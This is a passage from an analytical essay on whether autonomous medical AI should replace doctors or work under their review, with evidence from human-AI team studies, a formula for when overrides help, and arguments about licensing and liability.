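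Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania also favours licensing. He compares today's medical AI with American medicine in the early 20th century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national standards. Licensing would address his main complaint about Utah, that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The institute's health policy director attributes opposition mainly to doctors' fears for their income and jobs. That may be true of some doctors, but it doesn't address Smith's point about ulcers.

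The analogy with doctors is limited, partly because a company can replace the model behind its AI overnight. A fault in an AI also affects everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients. Suspending the AI's licence would leave all its users without the service at once. Another approach in Utah's slides would handle changes better by monitoring an AI's performance for drift throughout its use. Regulators could combine the two approaches by licensing one version of a model and requiring a new test after any major change.

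Supervision is a harder problem because the reviewers in Utah depend on what the AI asked and wrote down, whereas a senior doctor can question a trainee about a patient they have both seen. A digital residency would be more convincing if clinicians independently questioned a sample of the same patients, which would add costs only for that sample.

### How much care could AI take over?

The consultancy McKinsey estimated in October 2026 that AI can already do 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. The estimate covers what AI can do, not how many visits will take place without a clinician. Renewals are among the easiest tasks to hand over, but Doctronic's AI passed 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors reviewed the rest.

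The share of doctors' time saved could also be much smaller than the share of care that AI takes over. If AI handles the quickest fifth of tasks, it frees less than a fifth of doctors' time, and doctors then use some of that time to review its decisions. A doctor who spends one minute on an ordinary renewal and 40 seconds checking the AI's version saves only 20 seconds. To save much more, she would have to stop checking most of the renewals.

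## The case for removing the doctor, and the replies

Doctors would save time if they stopped checking an AI's renewals. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that removing the doctor could also improve care. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company. His father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, so both men could profit if AI took over more of doctors' work.

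Emanuel and colleagues argue for replacing doctors with AI over using AI to assist them, which they call "hybrid" care. They say AI already matches or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks, and they expect its lead to widen because AI is improving quickly while doctors may lose skill by relying on it. They also say that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to catch its mistakes makes the result worse. They conclude that AI will probably be ready to deliver some care without doctors by 2030.

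Most of the disagreement is about whether to have a doctor check the AI's work. A hospital could want that check even if it accepted that AI is better than its doctors.

### Five tasks

The five tasks are getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, choosing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They fill much of a GP's day. An emergency doctor also does all five, but must examine people and carry out procedures as well. Emanuel and colleagues accept that physical procedures will keep doctors involved.

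Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of the evidence for removing the doctor. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a Microsoft study of 56 difficult cases, the company's system was correct about four times as often as doctors, at 19.1% lower cost per case. But the doctors in the Microsoft study had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the study tested their memory as well as their judgement. Cases that most internists misdiagnose are also a poor sample of general practice, where the usual difficulty is spotting the one seriously ill person among many who will recover anyway.

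One of the cited studies did involve real patients. In a randomised trial from 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The difference is large and useful, but it may be due more to frequent adjustment than to better judgement, because patients can talk to software far more often than to a clinic.

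Eric Topol, a cardiologist, objected that the studies were not based on real-world medicine and that AI's superiority therefore "remains unproven" (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel agrees that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, but says such studies are hard to run because of the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists trials in which LLMs matched or beat clinicians at selected reasoning tasks, but also notes that most used written or simulated cases.

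The claim about the five tasks is well supported for written cases and much less so for patients in a clinic, where AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as the clinicians' but its plans were less practical. Most of the studies used models that are now old, so AI's lead on written cases is probably larger today.

That last point supports the prediction that the gap will widen, and it could widen even if doctors don't get worse. The evidence that they will get worse is weak, since studies of colonoscopy in Japan and Norway found no lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors.

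### Does adding a person make the AI worse?

The main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well people did using AI. At least 20 were in medicine. To compare tests with different scales, the researchers expressed each result in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a result of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

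In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The table compares the two analyses.

| | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
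| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

AI therefore usually helps people, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from experiments in which the AI outperformed people. In those experiments, people with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations above people alone but 0.54 below the AI alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination scored 0.46 above people alone.

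One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, with an AI accuracy of 73% in each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain the results, but they did not test it directly.

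Emanuel and colleagues describe these averages fairly, but the pattern does not hold in every trial. Doctors who used the model scored about as well as the model alone in two of the five LLM trials compared earlier, the one on management and the one with a customised GPT-4. Comparing doctor and model together with whichever did better alone in the same experiment is also slightly harsh on the combination, because chance partly determines which one scores higher.

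Emanuel and colleagues also cite Peng Liu and colleagues' review of 52 clinical studies. As quoted in Medical Economics, the review found that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone nor surpassed the best" of the two. This means that the doctor added no measurable benefit, not that the doctor did harm. Emanuel and colleagues need to show harm if they want to remove doctors for patients' sake and not just to save money.

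How the person and the AI share the work also matters. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and these showed a small gain that could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments also differed in other ways. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in Liu's review, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed over to the other.

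Another option is to combine answers from doctors and models without giving anyone a veto. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which combinations of doctors and LLMs were the most accurate, because people and models made different mistakes. This suggests that doctors have knowledge that the models lack. The problem in many trials may be that one doctor has to decide alone when to trust her own judgment and when to trust the model's answer.

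Emanuel and colleagues argue that doctors decide badly because they distrust algorithms. In roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted algorithmic advice and overrode it even after hearing that it was more accurate, and experts did so most. The wrongful overrides in the French kidney trial fit this explanation well. The Lahore doctors had the opposite problem and accepted errors that they should have recognised.

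Proponents of removing the doctor also compare medicine to chess. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. This implies that for some years the best teams were still better than computers that no person could beat alone. If medicine follows the same course, there will be a period when AI is better than doctors but works better still with their help. Chess is also an easy case for a computer because the board shows the whole position, whereas in a clinic someone may have to gather the information, for example by pressing on the patient's abdomen.

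### When overruling the AI pays

Emanuel told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who try to correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. A short formula shows when this is true.

Suppose the AI is right about a share *p* of patients and a clinician reviews every answer. She corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *r* of its right answers. The right answers that she leaves alone make up *p*(1 − *r*) of all patients, and the errors that she corrects make up (1 − *p*)*c*. The pair is therefore right with probability

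*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Checking helps only if the doctor corrects more errors than she introduces, so (1 − *p*)*c* must be larger than *pr*. This is true when *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *r*).

If a clinician corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 3% of its right answers (*r* = 0.03), the threshold is 0.5/0.53, or 94.3%. Her review improves the results when the AI's accuracy is below that threshold and worsens them when it is above. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 patients.

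| AI alone is right | Errors she corrects | Right answers she overrides | The pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 923 |
| 990 (99%) | 5 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 965 |

The clinician's ability is the same in both rows, but the better AI makes fewer errors for her to catch and gives more right answers that she might wrongly overturn. She improves the results only if she is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold is 9 for the first AI and 99 for the second. Her ratio is about 17, so she improves the first AI's results and worsens the second's.

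Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally harmful. At 99% AI accuracy, the doctor makes about six wrongful overrides for every AI error she corrects. Her checking therefore still reduces total harm if correcting an AI error prevents more than about six times the harm that a wrongful override causes. At Emanuel's 99.9%, it would have to prevent more than about 60 times the harm.

Wrongly overriding an AI can do more harm when the doctor removes a precaution than when the doctor adds one. Suppose the AI would send home a man with chest pain, but the doctor orders a scan for a torn aorta. If the AI was right, the man loses a few hours and receives some radiation. If it was wrong, the scan may save his life. But if the AI recommends the scan and the doctor wrongly cancels it, the man could die. A hospital could let doctors add precautions freely and require a second opinion before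 they dismiss a warning, although each unneeded scan also delays another patient.

The values 0.5 and 0.03 are invented. Few studies report *c* and *r*, but both can be calculated for the skin doctors who used the medical LLM CORA. CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions. The doctors' final answer was right in 33.7% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 10.4% of the decisions where CORA was right. That gives a threshold of about 76%, well below CORA's accuracy. The doctors scored 82.6% with CORA's help, about five points less than CORA alone.

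This supports Emanuel and colleagues and suggests that a wrongful override rate of 3% is optimistic. But those doctors were answering multiple-choice questions and had no patient to learn more from.

### What the formula leaves out

A clinician who examines the patient can find facts that the AI never had, which makes her better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson recalls that more than once, when she was a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but she felt that something was wrong and acted on it. She says that deferring to the data would have led to a different outcome each time. Her examples are a good reason to think that bedside impressions carry information, but they are weaker evidence about *r*, because a clinician easily forgets the times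 when she was uneasy and the patient was fine.

The AI's accuracy may also depend on the clinician. In the Boston comparison, the model worked from a history and an examination that someone else had recorded. A fair test of removing the doctor has to withhold the doctor's notes from the AI. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time with a doctor's findings but only 95% without them. Alone, it would do worse than the pair in the second row of the table, which is right 96.5% of the time.

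*c* and *r* are not fixed either. As an AI gets better, doctors may learn to trust it and override it less, which lowers *r*. They may also stop looking closely, which lowers *c*. The AI's remaining mistakes will tend to be harder to catch, which lowers *c* further. Emanuel's argument is strongest if doctors keep overriding at the same rate however good the AI becomes. Research on distrust of algorithms somewhat supports that assumption, but most of it involved people who had used a tool only briefly, and a doctor may feel differently after a year.

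Workload makes checking look worse. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours. That works out to 40 minutes of review for each error corrected with the 90% AI, and nearly seven hours with the 99% AI. A department that can't spare the time will get quicker reviews, which probably catch fewer errors. Reviewing also takes time from other work, such as examining the patients whose cases are hardest for the AI.

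The formula assumes that she reviews every patient, but she doesn't have to. Suppose software marks 100 of the 1,000 patients as doubtful, and those 100 include eight of the ten errors made by the 99% AI. The AI is right about 92% of the marked patients, which is below the threshold. If she reviews only them, she corrects four errors and wrongly overrides about three right answers. The pair is then right about 991 patients, compared with 990 for the AI alone and 965 when she reviews everyone.

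This is probably the best answer to the claim that adding a person makes a superior AI worse, because it adds a person only where the AI is weak. But it depends on identifying those cases, and models often give wrong answers with high confidence. If the software marked 100 patients at random, they would include only one error, and her review would do more harm than good.

### More than the visible task

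Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that a doctor's job is more than diagnosis and choice of treatment, and he compares it to a doorman's. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door saves his wages but loses someone who also called taxis, recognised regular guests and noticed people who shouldn't be there.

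The comparison fits primary care well. A woman who comes about her blood pressure tablets may mention as she is leaving that she has been falling. A GP who has known a man for years may be the only person who can persuade him to go to hospital. Nobody lists these things as tasks, so comparisons of AI with doctors don't measure them. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) adds in its introduction that patients will probably still value these things even as AI improves.

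The American Medical Association (AMA) makes a related argument in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it released within days of the *JAMA* essay. "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," the AMA writes, and doctors should help decide which work can safely pass to other staff, patients or technology. The AMA believes that some responsibilities should not change, including maintaining trust, exercising judgement and overseeing the use of technology.

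The point about judgement is the hardest for Emanuel and colleagues to answer. The AMA wants doctors to weigh competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. Two people with the same small risk of a heart attack may reasonably choose differently about spending a night in hospital, one because she lives alone and the other because he is caring for his wife. Such a decision has no single right answer to score in a study, and the formula does not account for it.

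But the AMA gives no evidence that doctors are better than AI at finding out what patients want, or that they have time to do so in a 13-minute visit. Its members' work is also at stake. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would presumably say no if a doctor were free, but some might say yes if they faced a 12-hour wait.

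The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internists, takes a similar position. *ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It* (2024) says that AI should enhance human intelligence, not supplant it. The ACP's ethics paper of August 2026, summarised in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026), again asks for AI to preserve physicians' judgement, and according to RheumNow it says doctors who use AI should keep their clinical judgement independent. Independent judgement has practical as well as ethical value, because a doctor who has only read the AI's draft has little to check it against. It should help her catch more of the AI's errors, but it won't stop her from overriding correct answers.

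Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied to Wachter in September. They reject the Oxford study of people using chatbots because the participants were acting out someone else's illness. They argue that a person with the worst headache of his life would say so, while a participant might type only "bad headache". The criticism is fair, though real patients also leave out details.

They also point out that AMIE was much better than doctors at drawing out complaints from actors playing patients, and that K Health's software gave better recommendations than the Cedars-Sinai doctors who had access to its advice. The second example is weaker than they suggest, because nobody knows how many of those doctors looked at the advice.

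They reply that keeping a doorman, unlike keeping a doctor, does not kill anyone. By an estimate they cite, doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and between 15% and 35% of older Americans living at home receive drugs that specialists list as inappropriate for their age. They compare a doctor working with AI to a human driver with automatic safety features, who by their figures still causes 70% more deaths than a driverless car would.

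This is a strong reply to anyone who defends doctors out of habit. If the AI is safer alone, they have to argue that the taxis and the greetings are worth the extra deaths. But the figures describe doctors who mostly worked without modern AI, so they don't show how many mistakes a doctor with AI would make. The driving comparison is also incomplete, because driverless cars have carried passengers on public roads, where crashes are easy to count, and no comparable record exists for an AI that diagnoses people without a doctor.

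Both sides also tend to treat the doctor's job as if it couldn't be divided. Wachter may be right that doctors do much besides diagnosis, but that doesn't mean they should make the final decision on the diagnosis. A clinic could let the AI choose the test and keep a doctor or nurse to examine the patient, explain the choice and learn what the patient wants. An AI might also choose tests better than a doctor without being able to do the rest of the doctor's work.

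### Better decisions and better health

Sumant Ranji raises a more basic objection to the evidence in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He writes that hospitals spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors followed guidelines, and learned that improving them does not necessarily improve care. Some processes had little effect on health, and the measures often missed trust, communication and unintended harm. Gathering facts, choosing tests and making diagnoses are also processes, so doing them better may not mean better care.

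His example is the randomised trial in Nairobi, where the notes improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall. The trial illustrates his point well, but it is a poor test of removing the clinician, because a clinician was present at every visit and often did not use the tool's advice.

The same standard should apply to the doctor's check. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI. But researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. The professional bodies are therefore asking hospitals to keep a safeguard whose effect on health is about as uncertain as the AI's.

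To test this directly, researchers could choose one task, such as adjusting blood pressure drugs, and randomly assign patients to a doctor, an AI, or an AI whose decisions a doctor reviews. They could tell from patients' blood pressure within months whether the review was helping. Detecting rare harms, such as a fall caused by too strong a dose, would require many more patients.

### Who is to blame when the AI is wrong

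Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, asks whether keeping a doctor in the loop is fair to the doctor. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports her question as Wachter recounted it. Suppose an AI has been right the last 20 times and its answers sound human, so the doctor has learned to trust it. If the next answer is badly wrong, the patient will sue the doctor.

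The problem grows as the AI improves. If an AI is right 90% of the time, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is only 12%, so a doctor gets regular reminders to be careful. At 99%, the chance is 82%. She may go weeks without seeing a mistake, yet she is legally expected to recognise one during a busy shift. In Lahore, planted errors misled trained doctors even though they had more than 12 minutes for each case.

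The strongest reply is that someone has to be accountable to the patient, and a doctor who could lose her licence has good reason to be careful. The AMA counts accountability among the things that technology alone can't provide. But holding the doctor responsible makes patients safer only if she could have prevented the mistake. If she had no time to check the AI's output, or no information that the AI lacked, her sign-off mainly protects the company that sold the AI.

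Blame also affects how doctors use AI. If courts punish a doctor for following wrong advice but seldom for rejecting right advice, she has a reason to override the AI more often, which raises *r* and makes the case for removing her look stronger. If they punish her mainly for departing from the AI, she has a reason to approve everything, which makes her review a formality. Courts could avoid both problems by judging whether she made a reasonable effort with the time and information she had, but the hospital would then have to show that it had given her enough time and information.

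Mello's objection is therefore an argument against keeping the doctor only to take the blame, not for removing the doctor in general. Giving the doctor fewer cases to review or making the company share the liability could address it.

Emanuel himself says that responsibility for mistakes, regulatory approval and payment must all be settled before autonomous AI can spread widely. He also expects the public to forgive deaths caused by people more readily than deaths caused by machines. epocrates notes that American payment systems have no category for care delivered without a clinician. According to Owens, the FDA began to address approval in an August 2026 discussion paper that considers assessing generative AI somewhat as regulators assess doctors.

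The 2030 date is plausible for narrow tasks, since Utah has already written rules for prescription renewals without a doctor's approval. Emanuel and colleagues predict only that AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of work, which allows for a very slow start. Liability may be the hardest of the three problems. A company that says doctors make its AI worse should be willing to accept the liability that doctors now bear. Doctronic has insurance, but it still tried to cap what an injured patient could recover.
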